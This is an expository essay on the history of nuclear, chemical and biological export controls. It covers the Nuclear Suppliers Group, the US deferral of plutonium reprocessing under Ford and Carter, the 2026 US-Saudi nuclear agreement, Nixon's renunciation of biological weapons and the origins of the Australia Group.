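The seven governments could not agree on whether a buyer had to accept safeguards at all its nuclear facilities, known as full-scope safeguards, or only on what it imported. Requiring full-scope safeguards would have ended trade with India unless India opened its entire program. British officials believed in 1975 that four of the seven governments supported the requirement and that two more would follow if France did. France refused because it regarded the NPT as discriminatory and did not want a nuclear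 version of CoCom, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. British diplomats suggested a compromise called "contamination", under which any facility that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. The Americans expected the French to dislike this almost as much as full-scope safeguards.

Governments with nuclear weapons also made sure the rules did not restrict their own arsenals. The guidelines of the 1970s covered only exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, and Britain listed protecting its status as a nuclear-weapon state among its aims in the talks. In the early 1990s, its defense ministry worried that members might apply new dual-use rules to Britain and make it harder to buy goods for its weapons program. Stewart's archival evidence therefore partly supports the complaint about unequal possession. The same rules were much less one-sided for Canada or Japan, which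 had no weapons program to protect.

Members kept their early meetings secret, partly to avoid looking like a cartel. The press found out, and in 1978 the members published the guidelines through the IAEA. By Stewart's account, France had told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would cancel the reprocessing plant. West Germany kept its contract with Brazil. The full group then stopped meeting for more than thirteen years. France feared that another meeting would convince developing countries that the suppliers were combining against them. The Carter administration, which was giving up reprocessing at home, put its effort into an international study of nuclear fuel instead.

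Pakistan benefited from the pause. In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy an industrial component, also used in elevators, for a uranium enrichment program. No control list covered the component, and the group was not seriously discussing dual-use goods. In late 1978 Britain decided to control it, then approached five countries that it thought made the component and six more that might be able to. The trade official who accepted the decision doubted that it would work and worried about its effect on ordinary exports. By then Pakistan had working centrifuges for enriching uranium.

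Stewart argues that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have become the forum for controlling such goods. That seems right, but it might not have stopped Pakistan. The members would have included France, which wanted to handle the matter informally, and Britain, which hesitated to involve the Soviet Union for fear that Moscow would use the issue to draw Pakistan closer.

### The rules since 1992

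After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons program. Iraq had bought dual-use goods that no supplier list covered and used them to make equipment that was on the trigger list. The suppliers met again at The Hague in March 1991 and adopted much stronger rules in Warsaw a year later. By then France was joining the NPT, which removed its objection to full-scope safeguards.

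The group describes its current rules in a document that the IAEA circulates, IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The main ones are these:

| Rule | What it asks of members | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger list | Sell nuclear material, equipment and related technology only under safeguards | 1978 |
| Dual-use list | License listed industrial goods that could help a weapons program | 1992 |
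| Full-scope safeguards | Sell trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepts safeguards at all its facilities | 1992 |
| Denial notices | Report refusals of dual-use sales, and consult the refusing member before approving the same sale | 1992 |
| Non-Proliferation Principle | Refuse a sale that might contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer meets every other condition | 1994 |
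| Catch-all control | Control unlisted goods when a buyer may want them for a weapons program | 2004 |

Full-scope safeguards mainly affect countries outside the NPT, since the treaty's non-nuclear members already accept such inspections. The 1994 principle covers countries that join the treaty and cheat, as Iraq did.

Denial notices address a problem of competition among suppliers, which is that one may quietly fill an order another has refused. A government that refuses an order notifies all the members, and any member that wants the business must first consult that government. The member can still sell after consulting, so the refusing government has no veto.

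Members took longer to agree on rules for enrichment and reprocessing. In 1992 they could agree only to keep exercising restraint, and they argued about the subject for most of the next two decades. In 2011 they adopted specific tests, which IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) made public. The buyer must belong to the NPT, comply with its safeguards agreement and accept the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol. For now, a regional inspection system can substitute for the protocol, which suits Argentina and Brazil because they inspect each other and have not signed it. Suppliers should also sell enrichment plants on terms that keep the buyer from copying the technology. Members reviewed the enrichment rules in 2024 and left them unchanged.

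The group has no secretariat or general budget, and its consensus rule does not cover individual sales. Each government issues its own licenses under its own law, so a member that breaks the guidelines faces little more than complaints. Russia agreed to supply India with a power plant in the 1990s despite the rule on full-scope safeguards, and China has sold reactors to Pakistan. The members agreed to waive the safeguards rule for India in 2008.

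### What the controls have achieved

Far fewer countries try to build nuclear weapons than once did. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the political scientist, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Miller attributes the decline to something other than the NSG, whose guidelines appeared in 1978.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that although American sanctions failed to halt nuclear weapons programs already under way, the threat of them deterred other governments from starting. American law made that threat credible from the late 1970s. Its success is hard to see because the countries most afraid of sanctions never did anything to incur them. Miller also finds that countries more dependent on the United States were more likely to abstain. This suggests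 that American pressure mattered more than the supplier group, whose rules applied to buyers whether or not they depended on Washington. Other causes may have contributed, though. By the 1980s, most countries had joined the NPT, and several of the most likely candidates had already decided whether to pursue nuclear weapons.

Export controls have had a more direct effect on countries that did start a nuclear program. Lisa Langdon Koch, in *Frustration and Delay* (2019), argues that supply controls seldom stop a program but make it slower and less efficient. A government that cannot buy a part has to accept a poorer substitute, use middlemen or learn to make the part at home. In Argentina and Brazil, such delays may have allowed time for motives to change. The two countries ended their nuclear rivalry around 1990 and joined the group a few years later. But both had by then developed enrichment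 on their own, so politics probably mattered more than any shortage of imports.

The physicist R. Scott Kemp thinks that governments rely far too much on controlling supply. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he considers it "misguided" to believe that most countries need foreign technology to build a bomb. Kemp studied how twenty countries developed centrifuges and found that many had built working machines with little or no outside help, often with small teams. If he is right, a country that wants to enrich uranium can eventually do it, and outsiders would do better to work on its motives.

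Kemp's history is good evidence that imports are not strictly necessary, but weaker evidence that they make no difference. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya all went to great trouble to buy abroad, which suggests that buying saved them time or spared them failures. Libya, the clearest case, ordered a whole enrichment program from foreign suppliers and still had very little of it working when it gave up in 2003. Controls probably hold back countries with little industry of their own more than those that could manage without help.

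Matthew Kroenig's statistical research found that countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance, such as help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In *Exporting the Bomb*, which he discussed at a Carnegie Endowment event (2010), he argues that governments give such help mainly for strategic reasons. They are more willing to help a country that shares an enemy with them, and less willing to help one in a region where they can use military power, because a new nuclear power there would limit their freedom to act.

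That is a serious problem for the two-supplier example, which assumes that the buyer's bomb harms every supplier equally. By helping Pakistan, China helped an opponent of India, so it may have seen the Pakistani bomb as a gain. A government that fears the bomb but wants the contract has a reason to join an agreement to refuse together, but a government that wants the buyer to succeed does not.

Eliza Gheorghe puts more weight on competition. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) argues that when suppliers compete without a cartel to restrain them, buyers can play them off against one another and get sensitive technology on easy terms. Great powers try to limit these transfers, and Gheorghe expects them to succeed most often when one power dominates and least often when several do, especially if those powers are bitter rivals. The group's history fits this reasonably well,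 since it stalled during the Cold War and became effective in the early 1990s, when the United States had no equal. But Iraq's program came to light and France changed its policy in the same years, and Stewart's archival evidence shows officials responding to those events. Because these changes coincided, the group's revival alone cannot show which cause mattered most.

The worst failure came from private trade. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from URENCO, a European enrichment company, and used the company's suppliers to equip Pakistan's program before selling the technology abroad. By the time investigators exposed his network in 2004, it had drawn on people and companies in more than thirty countries, some of them members of the group. Denial notices did little to stop it, because companies often sold dual-use goods under false descriptions or through countries with weak controls, which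 left no refusals to report. In 2004 the group adopted its catch-all rule, and the UN Security Council required all states to control such exports. Both measures closed gaps, but by then the network had operated for well over a decade.

### The dispute over peaceful use

Many developing countries complain that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they did not elect, has rewritten their right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV of the NPT. The treaty requires only safeguards, but the suppliers have added conditions on enrichment and reprocessing, on passing goods to other countries, and on dual-use items.

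Iran was the loudest critic in the 1990s. *Goalposts and Gameplans* (Howard 1998) recounts that before the 1995 conference Iran called for all NPT members to replace "private, secretive and nonrepresentative groupings of limited membership". At the conference it proposed phasing out both the Zangger Committee and the NSG. Bangladesh, Botswana and Panama were among those that wanted a new approach. In 1997 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, asked for an end to the groups' "unilaterally enforced restrictive measures". Howard distinguishes a small number of non-aligned governments hostile to the whole system from a majority that wanted it more open and accountable. South Africa, one of the leading reformers, was itself a member of the NSG, having joined in 1995.

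The suppliers reply that their controls rarely stop legitimate trade. In the document circulated by the IAEA, they state that few NPT members have been refused listed items and that almost all refusals concerned countries with uninspected nuclear programs. They also point out that other governments asked for some of these rules. A committee of the 1990 review conference recommended full-scope safeguards before the group adopted them, and the treaty's members endorsed the policy in 1995. Most of the group's members import much of what they use and must give the same assurances as any other buyer. In a May presentation, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) added that common rules create a "level playing field" for exporters.

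The figures on refusals are less reassuring than they seem because they leave out governments that expected a refusal and never placed an order. Outsiders also cannot check the figures, since the group keeps its notices confidential. The legal argument is more evenly balanced. Article IV gives countries a right to develop nuclear energy, but it does not oblige any company to sell them a plant. A buyer refused by one seller can try another, but if nearly every seller imposes the same conditions, the right is worth much less in practice. The group exists to get sellers to impose the same conditions.

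The complaint is fairly weak for ordinary reactors, because an NPT member under full safeguards can usually buy one. It is stronger for enrichment and reprocessing. Countries that already have such plants keep them, while newcomers must pass a series of tests and may then get only equipment they cannot copy. But there is a good reason to limit these plants, because they bring a country closest to a bomb. Suppliers could make the limits fairer by accepting similar ones at home.

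Critics also sometimes blame the group for what one government did alone. In the 1990s Russia agreed to finish a power reactor at Bushehr in Iran. The deal broke neither group's rules, but the United States persuaded Ukraine to withdraw from supplying the turbines, and China not to sell Iran a chemical that was on neither trigger list. Howard argues that pressure of this kind can be far more effective than the multilateral rules, and harder to reconcile with fairness. If the supplier groups had been abolished, Iran would still have faced this pressure, but without a published standard by which to object to it.

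In *Strengthening Legitimacy and Political Will for Nuclear Trade Controls*, Hibbs (2013) reports that many non-nuclear states will not accept further trade controls until the advanced countries share technology and the nuclear powers disarm. One remedy would be a global treaty on nuclear trade negotiated by all states, but Hibbs warns that governments might treat the existing rules as less legitimate during the talks, and that the talks might never succeed. He prefers gradual changes, such as a formal commitment by the group to Article IV and better compliance by its members.

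The same arguments came up at the 2026 review conference. Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, said that work on nonproliferation and disarmament should proceed simultaneously, according to a United Nations transcript. China, an NSG member since 2004, described peaceful nuclear energy as an "inalienable right" in *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China* (Shen, 2026). Suppliers without nuclear weapons also defend controls themselves. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (Vienna Group of Ten, 2024), a working paper from eleven such countries including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, covers export controls alongside the treaty banning nuclear tests. These countries ask others to accept limits on trade and the nuclear powers to accept limits on their weapons, so the complaint about unequal possession has little force against them.

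### The group in 2026

The group marked its fiftieth anniversary in 2025. The Argentine ambassador Gustavo Zlauvinen became chair for 2025–26. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had all chaired the group before, and all three once had nuclear programs that suppliers distrusted. Their role in the group suggests that countries once denied nuclear technology can later help to run it, after they give up the option of nuclear weapons.

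No country has joined the group since Serbia in 2013. Six countries outside it (India, Israel, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates) have declared that they follow its guidelines. They have no vote on future rules, and nobody in the group checks whether they comply.

The group's technical work continues, with members agreeing on changes to their control lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The IAEA published the combined revisions in April 2026. Political questions are harder because Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States are all members, and any of them can block a decision. The most recent common position on North Korea quoted in the group's 2026 account of itself dates from 2019. If Gheorghe is right about great-power rivalry, sensitive exports will be harder to restrain than they were in the 1990s.

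Another difficulty is that a buyer the members refuse can try a supplier outside the group. Hibbs estimated in 2013 that perhaps 150 countries were making goods that could count as dual-use nuclear items, about three times the number of governments in the group.

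## The United States gives up plutonium reprocessing, 1976–1981

In the late 1970s, Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter held back the commercial reprocessing of used reactor fuel in the United States, a business that American companies were preparing to enter. They did this partly so that they could ask other governments to do without reprocessing too. Few cases test so directly whether a supplier can lead by example.

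Without reprocessing, the plutonium in used fuel stays mixed with highly radioactive waste. In the 1960s and early 1970s the nuclear industry expected uranium to run short, so it planned to recycle plutonium in ordinary reactors and later to use it in breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. The National Academies warned that this "plutonium economy" would put large amounts of bomb material in civilian plants and in transit between them. A single breeder's fuel load could contain enough plutonium for 50 weapons.

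### Two presidents' decisions

The United States tried to keep reprocessing from other countries before it limited its own. By October 1976 it already refused to export reprocessing technology and had pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their plans. In his *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, President Gerald Ford (1976) then announced that the United States would stop treating reprocessing as a "necessary and inevitable" step and would delay its commercial use. He reasoned that domestic policy had to be compatible with what the United States asked of other countries. He called on all nations to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years, and he offered reliable fuel supplies to countries that went without such plants. He also admitted that the United States could not control the technology alone, since it supplied less than half of the world's reactor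 exports.

Ford had domestic reasons too. He made the statement five days before a presidential election, as an account published by PBS points out. His opponent, Carter, had already come out against reprocessing. *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (2002) argues that this position let Carter promise environmentalists action on nuclear weapons while assuring the industry that he did not oppose nuclear power.

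Carter went further once in office. In his *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977), he deferred commercial reprocessing "indefinitely" and refused federal support for completing a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. He also postponed commercial breeder reactors and kept the export embargo. Cross and Smith write in *The Reagan Administration's Nonproliferation Nonpolicy* (1984) that the deferral was meant both to lead by example and to answer the suspicion that the United States had taken its hard line for commercial reasons.

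The American example could persuade other countries by showing that the United States was sincere and by offering some evidence that a large nuclear power program could run without plutonium fuel. But the sacrifice was fairly small for a country with its own oil and very large coal reserves. Carter's decision also did not restrict military plutonium production, and he planned to expand American uranium enrichment, the other sensitive technology, and sell the fuel abroad. A skeptical customer could conclude that the United States was giving up a business it did not need while expanding one in which it was a leading seller.

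In remarks reprinted in *Nuclear Power Policy* (1977), Carter said that the United States was not trying to impose its will on Japan, France, Britain and Germany, which already had reprocessing plants and lacked oil supplies like America's. This was realistic, but it exempted the countries with the largest plutonium plans, so the request applied mainly to newcomers.

### The 1978 Act

Congress turned most of Carter's policy into law with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Cross and Smith describe its main terms:

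- A buyer had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, a condition that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted only in 1992.
- The United States would end nuclear exports to a country that broke its safeguards agreement or exploded a nuclear device.
- The president had to seek new terms in all existing cooperation agreements.
- Guaranteed fuel supplies would go only to countries that agreed not to build enrichment or reprocessing plants.

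The third requirement caused the most trouble with allies. The United States had no veto over the reprocessing of American fuel in EURATOM, the European nuclear community, and the law provided for cutting off cooperation if the Europeans did not grant one. *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions* (1980), a secret paper that Carter's officials wrote for him, reported that the Europeans resented this threat. Japan, Sweden and Switzerland, which were subject to such a veto, resented being treated less favorably than EURATOM. Most countries had come to see the United States as an unreliable supplier, although it had generally met its commitments. Developing countries considered the restraints discriminatory and contrary to the NPT.

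Ford had warned in 1976 that nothing would damage nonproliferation more than arbitrary interruptions in supply, and the 1978 Act gave customers reason to fear them. A country unsure of its American fuel had a better argument for reprocessing its own spent fuel, so this attempt at denial weakened the case against reprocessing that Ford and Carter were making by example.

### The fuel-cycle evaluation

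Carter also proposed a joint technical study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran from 1977 to 1980. He told reporters that allied leaders' public support for such a study was "very significant", because nuclear power divided voters in almost all their countries. The study let governments reconsider their plans without appearing to give in to Washington.

Carter's officials found the evaluation's results "both encouraging and disappointing". Many countries now recognized that plutonium fuel posed a proliferation risk. The evaluation had found that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors was marginally economic at best, that waste disposal did not require reprocessing, and that the world could probably produce enough uranium for existing reactor types into the early twenty-first century.

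But most of the major industrial countries kept their plans. They worried more than the United States did about energy security and wanted breeders as insurance. Belgium, Italy, West Germany and Japan also wanted to keep the option of recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors, while Britain and France made money by reprocessing other countries' fuel. The evaluation even strengthened their position by acknowledging breeder programs in advanced countries as legitimate. The officials' paper is fairly good evidence on these points because they wrote it to help the president decide what to do next and reported failures that a public statement would probably have left out.

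### The dispute over Tokai

Japan had just finished a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai when Carter announced his policy. The plant's fuel came from the United States, so Japan needed American permission to start it. Japan depended heavily on imported oil and saw the plant as a step toward energy independence. The dispute became highly emotional there.

In August 1977 Carter agreed to let the plant operate under conditions listed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance*. Japan had to say publicly that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors was premature, support the fuel-cycle evaluation, postpone major steps toward a much larger plant, and separate only as much plutonium as its advanced reactor research needed. It also had to give IAEA inspectors the fullest possible access, including continuous inspection.

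*Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan* reports that the final agreement allowed Tokai to process up to 99 tons of fuel, with the plutonium going into storage for an initial two years. Used fuel is roughly 1% plutonium, and the IAEA assumes eight kilograms per bomb, so even this limited run could yield enough for about a hundred bombs. Japan accepted the American view that recycling was premature, but it got to run its plant, and other countries that wanted to reprocess could now cite Japan as a precedent.

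Washington dropped its opposition to Japan's Tokai plant partly because it valued the alliance with Japan. The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) draws on declassified documents showing that Mike Mansfield, the American ambassador, helped persuade the administration to treat Japan as an increasingly important political partner.

### Example and pressure

The order of events helps separate the effect of the American example from that of American pressure.

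| Case | What happened | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Gave up a French reprocessing plant before Ford's October 1976 statement | Pressure |
| Taiwan | Agreed to forgo reprocessing before the same statement; the United States stopped experimental work in 1977 | Pressure |
| Pakistan | France withdrew from its contract for a reprocessing plant in 1978 | Pressure, perhaps helped by the example |
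| Brazil | West Germany kept its contract to supply enrichment and reprocessing technology | Neither worked |
| Japan | Started Tokai under limits | Pressure, with concessions |
| Britain and France | Went ahead with large new reprocessing plants | Neither worked |

Cross and Smith credit Carter with stopping the South Korean purchase, but three months before Carter took office, Ford welcomed South Korea's decision to cancel it. The United States had not yet given up reprocessing at home when South Korea cancelled, so its example cannot explain the decision. South Korea's dependence on American troops and nuclear fuel is enough to explain it.

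The American example more plausibly influenced France. Cross and Smith cite congressional testimony by the analyst Brian Chow that the American deferral was instrumental in persuading France and Britain to change their reprocessing policies. France withdrew from the Pakistani contract in 1978, more than a year after Carter's announcement, so the example could have influenced that decision. It probably made the American request easier to accept, because French officials could no longer suspect that the United States wanted the reprocessing business for itself. But France continued reprocessing at home, so it followed the United States only on exports.

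Pressure also had limits. According to the 1980 paper, more than 70% of European and Japanese spent fuel would be outside American control by 2000 if EURATOM refused new controls, and about half would be even if it agreed. A veto on sending American fuel to the new British and French plants would fall almost entirely on Japan, which had already committed to paying 27% of the plants' construction costs and had been more helpful than the Europeans on nonproliferation. Neither method had made real progress with India, Pakistan or South Africa.

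### Reagan's reversal and the missing industry

President Reagan ended the policy against commercial reprocessing in 1981. He promised to keep restricting sensitive exports, "particularly where the danger of proliferation demands", which left room for exports to trusted countries. Carter's advisers had disagreed about giving Japan long-term permission to reprocess American-supplied fuel. Granting it became official policy under Reagan, according to the National Security Archive (2018). The United States was no longer forgoing reprocessing to set an example, but it still denied the technology to countries it distrusted.

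American companies were now free to reprocess, but no commercial industry followed. Cost explains this better than a continuing ban does. *Tribute to Jimmy Carter* (Clements, 2024) mentions the costs, but also says that a prohibition on reprocessing has held ever since. Nuclear power grew much more slowly than planners had expected, which produced a glut of cheap uranium. By the mid-1980s the National Academies considered plutonium recycling "clearly uneconomical". The Barnwell project had ended by then, as had the plan for a breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee.

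The effect of the American example is hard to judge because cheap uranium would have discouraged reprocessing whatever the United States did. Keeny, in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, argues that two decades of history vindicated Carter. Those decades did bear out his forecast that nuclear power could manage without plutonium, but they don't show that his example persuaded anyone.

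The American example failed to persuade Britain, France and Japan because these energy-poor allies had different interests. They knew what the United States had done and why, and they carried on with their own programs. In 1980 Carter's officials calculated that if European and Japanese programs went exactly as planned, they could produce over 350 tons more plutonium by 2000 than their advanced reactors needed, enough for more than 40,000 bombs. Japan did build up a large surplus, and it did not announce that it would reduce its stockpile until 2018.

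On a more favorable view, the policy made plutonium fuel look optional. Joseph Nye, who helped design it, claimed in 1979 that international interest in burning plutonium in ordinary reactors had greatly diminished. He had a stake in saying so, but the fuel-cycle evaluation supports him to some extent. Before 1976 most governments had assumed that reprocessing was the next stage of nuclear power, and by 1980 its supporters had to argue for it. The United States could hardly have started that argument while subsidizing Barnwell. Its example therefore probably helped dissuade countries that had not yet invested in reprocessing, though falling uranium prices did more.

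### Later pledges and requests

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates permanently gave up both enrichment and reprocessing to obtain an American nuclear cooperation agreement, going further than the United States ever had. American officials call these terms the "gold standard". But an understanding attached to the agreement lets the Emirates seek new terms if the United States treats another Middle Eastern country more favorably.

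Saudi Arabia may now be that country. It refused the gold standard for more than a decade, and in July 2026 the Trump administration signed an agreement without it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the two governments will spend two years studying whether to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia, possibly with American technology. Enrichment could reach 5%, or 20% after a further study. Saudi Arabia does not have to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, although the supplier guidelines on sensitive plants call for it. Inspectors would get extra access only at sites covered by the agreement.

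The United States has never before supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, and Saudi leaders have said they would seek a bomb if Iran built one. Supporters of supplying it answer that Russia or China would otherwise do so with fewer safeguards. That is possible, but neither has supplied it yet, despite existing nuclear ties with Saudi Arabia. The commercial case also looks weak, since a 2022 international survey described Saudi uranium deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine.

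After the signing, Trump announced that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel. Saudi Arabia did not respond, according to Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026). The text sent to Congress contains no such condition. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, AGSI expects the agreement to take effect later that month.

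South Korea has noticed the difference in treatment. Kim (2026) recalls in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* that South Korea failed to get advance consent to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material when it renegotiated its own agreement in 2015. That agreement did let a joint commission approve enrichment below 20%, and in November 2025 Trump dropped long-standing American opposition to using this option. Park (2026) reported in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* that formal talks began in June 2026. They do not involve American enrichment technology. After the Saudi signing, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) demanded equal treatment. The complaint is stronger than it was in 2013, when South Koreans could compare themselves only with Japan, which had built its plants decades earlier.

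The United States is also reconsidering reprocessing at home. The Biden administration paid for research on it, and in May 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to evaluate commercial reprocessing and to offer surplus plutonium to companies as reactor fuel. South Korea wants permission to reprocess as well as to enrich. If an American commercial plant opens, Washington will no longer be able to argue that a large nuclear power program doesn't need reprocessing, and will have to refuse South Korea on grounds of trust or regional security instead.

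## Chemical and biological weapons and the Australia Group

Presidents Ford and Carter held back reprocessing but kept the US nuclear arsenal. President Richard Nixon had gone further in November 1969 by giving up biological weapons, an entire class of weapons that the United States had already built. Two treaties have since banned biological and chemical weapons for every member, and all the governments in the Australia Group, the main supplier group for related goods, have joined both. If countries resented export controls mainly because others had weapons that they did not, controls on chemical and biological goods should cause little resentment.

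### Nixon's renunciation

By the late 1960s the US Army had weapons designed to spread disease among people and crops. Under American doctrine, their purpose was to deter biological attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Soon after taking office, Nixon ordered the first study of chemical and biological policy in more than 15 years, according to the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969).

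When Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, he warned that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". There were also practical reasons for the decision, since the weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied the administration, argued that a cheap means of mass killing would mostly help countries that could not afford the bomb. For a nuclear power, giving up biological weapons was therefore partly a way to limit their spread.

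Public opinion also influenced Nixon's decision to renounce offensive biological weapons. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve agent trial, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

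*National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, published by the Office of the Historian, sets out the terms on which the United States renounced lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and limited its program to defensive research. The memorandum still allowed research into offensive aspects of disease agents where defense required it, and a foreign government could not easily tell such work from a weapons program. Nixon kept the chemical stockpile and promised only not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals. That promise did not cover the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

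In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. The Army destroyed its agents and munitions between 1971 and 1973 and turned part of its research and production complex over to civilian medical work. The Central Intelligence Agency breached the president's order by secretly keeping a small store of toxins, which Senate investigators exposed in 1975. The breach was far smaller in scale than the program Nixon had ended.

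### From renunciation to treaty

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons before Nixon's announcement, but the Soviet Union and many non-aligned states wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time. Nixon endorsed the British approach. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its objection, and that August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

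Nixon's decision made the treaty much easier to negotiate, because the United States no longer had a biological arsenal to protect. According to the Office of the Historian, the administration also hoped the announcement would lead the Senate to ratify both the treaty and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons. But the Senate ratified neither during Nixon's first term, and the United States joined both only in 1975.

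The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council. The ban applied equally to all members, but the United States, the Soviet Union and the other three permanent members of the Council could each veto an investigation of themselves.

### The secret Soviet program

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization founded in the early 1970s that presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

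In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had continued in violation of the treaty. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on site visits and exchanges of data, according to *Biological Agents and Associated Equipment and Technical Data*, a late-1990s account by the US Bureau of Export Administration. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

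The Soviet response to American restraint is the strongest evidence in the history of chemical and biological weapons against expecting a rival to return unilateral restraint. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly ran a biological weapons program for about twenty years. American restraint was also fairly easy to see, since the Army gave up its production plant and reporters could visit.

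But the case does not show that American restraint caused the Soviet expansion. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and might have enlarged its program anyway to keep up with advances in genetics. Some former Soviet scientists said that they and their superiors had assumed the American renunciation was a trick. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later argued that US intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a continuing American program. If so, the Soviet Union expanded its program partly because it believed that the United States still had one.

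The United States also lost little military security through the Soviet deception, because it still had nuclear weapons. A state that gave up its only deterrent would have taken a much greater risk. Nixon's decision was sound given his main reasons for giving up the weapons, which did not depend on the Soviet Union doing the same. The mistake was to treat a promise with no inspections behind it as evidence of what the Soviet Union was doing.

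### One rule for all members

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, was meant to avoid this weakness. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to oversee the destruction of stockpiles and inspect chemical plants. Only four UN-recognized states have not ratified it, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
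|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1970 | 1975 | 1997 |
| **Who may keep the weapon** | Five states | No member | No member, after a period for destruction |
| **Routine inspections** | Compulsory only for non-nuclear-weapon states | None | Compulsory for all members with relevant facilities |
| **Promise of peaceful trade** | Article IV | Article X | Article XI |

The United States was slow to meet its obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It was due to destroy its declared stockpile by 2007, received an extension to April 2012 and missed that deadline too, mainly because of safety problems, rising costs and local opposition to incineration. In 2011 the convention's members agreed, with only Iran voting against, to let countries that missed the deadline finish the work under extra reporting requirements.

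On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition, at an Army depot in Kentucky. Russia had announced in 2017 that it had finished destroying its own declared stockpile. The United States had missed its deadlines, which gave Iran fair grounds to complain of unequal treatment, since a weaker country that did the same might have faced a much harsher response. Destroying the stockpile largely removed those grounds.

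The convention's rules apply equally to all members, but not all have complied. In 2018 attackers in England poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, and Britain held Russia responsible. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but hid part of its arsenal. In May 2026 the OPCW reported a significant discovery of undeclared Syrian munitions and chemicals from before the government fell in December 2024.

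The United States has also resisted some inspections. Its 1998 law implementing the chemical convention allows the president to refuse a short-notice inspection on national security grounds. In 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the biological convention, arguing that they would not catch cheaters and would put defense and commercial secrets at risk. That decision made it harder for other countries to prove that they deserved access to sensitive goods.

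Another version of the complaint about unequal possession concerns nuclear weapons. Egypt has refused to join the chemical convention while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The argument is that a state with nuclear weapons gives up little by renouncing chemical ones, while its neighbor gives up the only comparable weapon it could afford. This explains why some states hold out, but does little to justify keeping a weapon that Egypt's neighbors would also have to fear.

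### How the Australia Group works

In early 1984 a UN team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. The Australia Group's *History* explains that Iraq had obtained at least some of the chemicals and materials through legitimate trade. Several governments responded with export controls, but the rules differed from country to country and buyers tried to exploit the gaps. Australia therefore invited the governments concerned to align their controls. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985.

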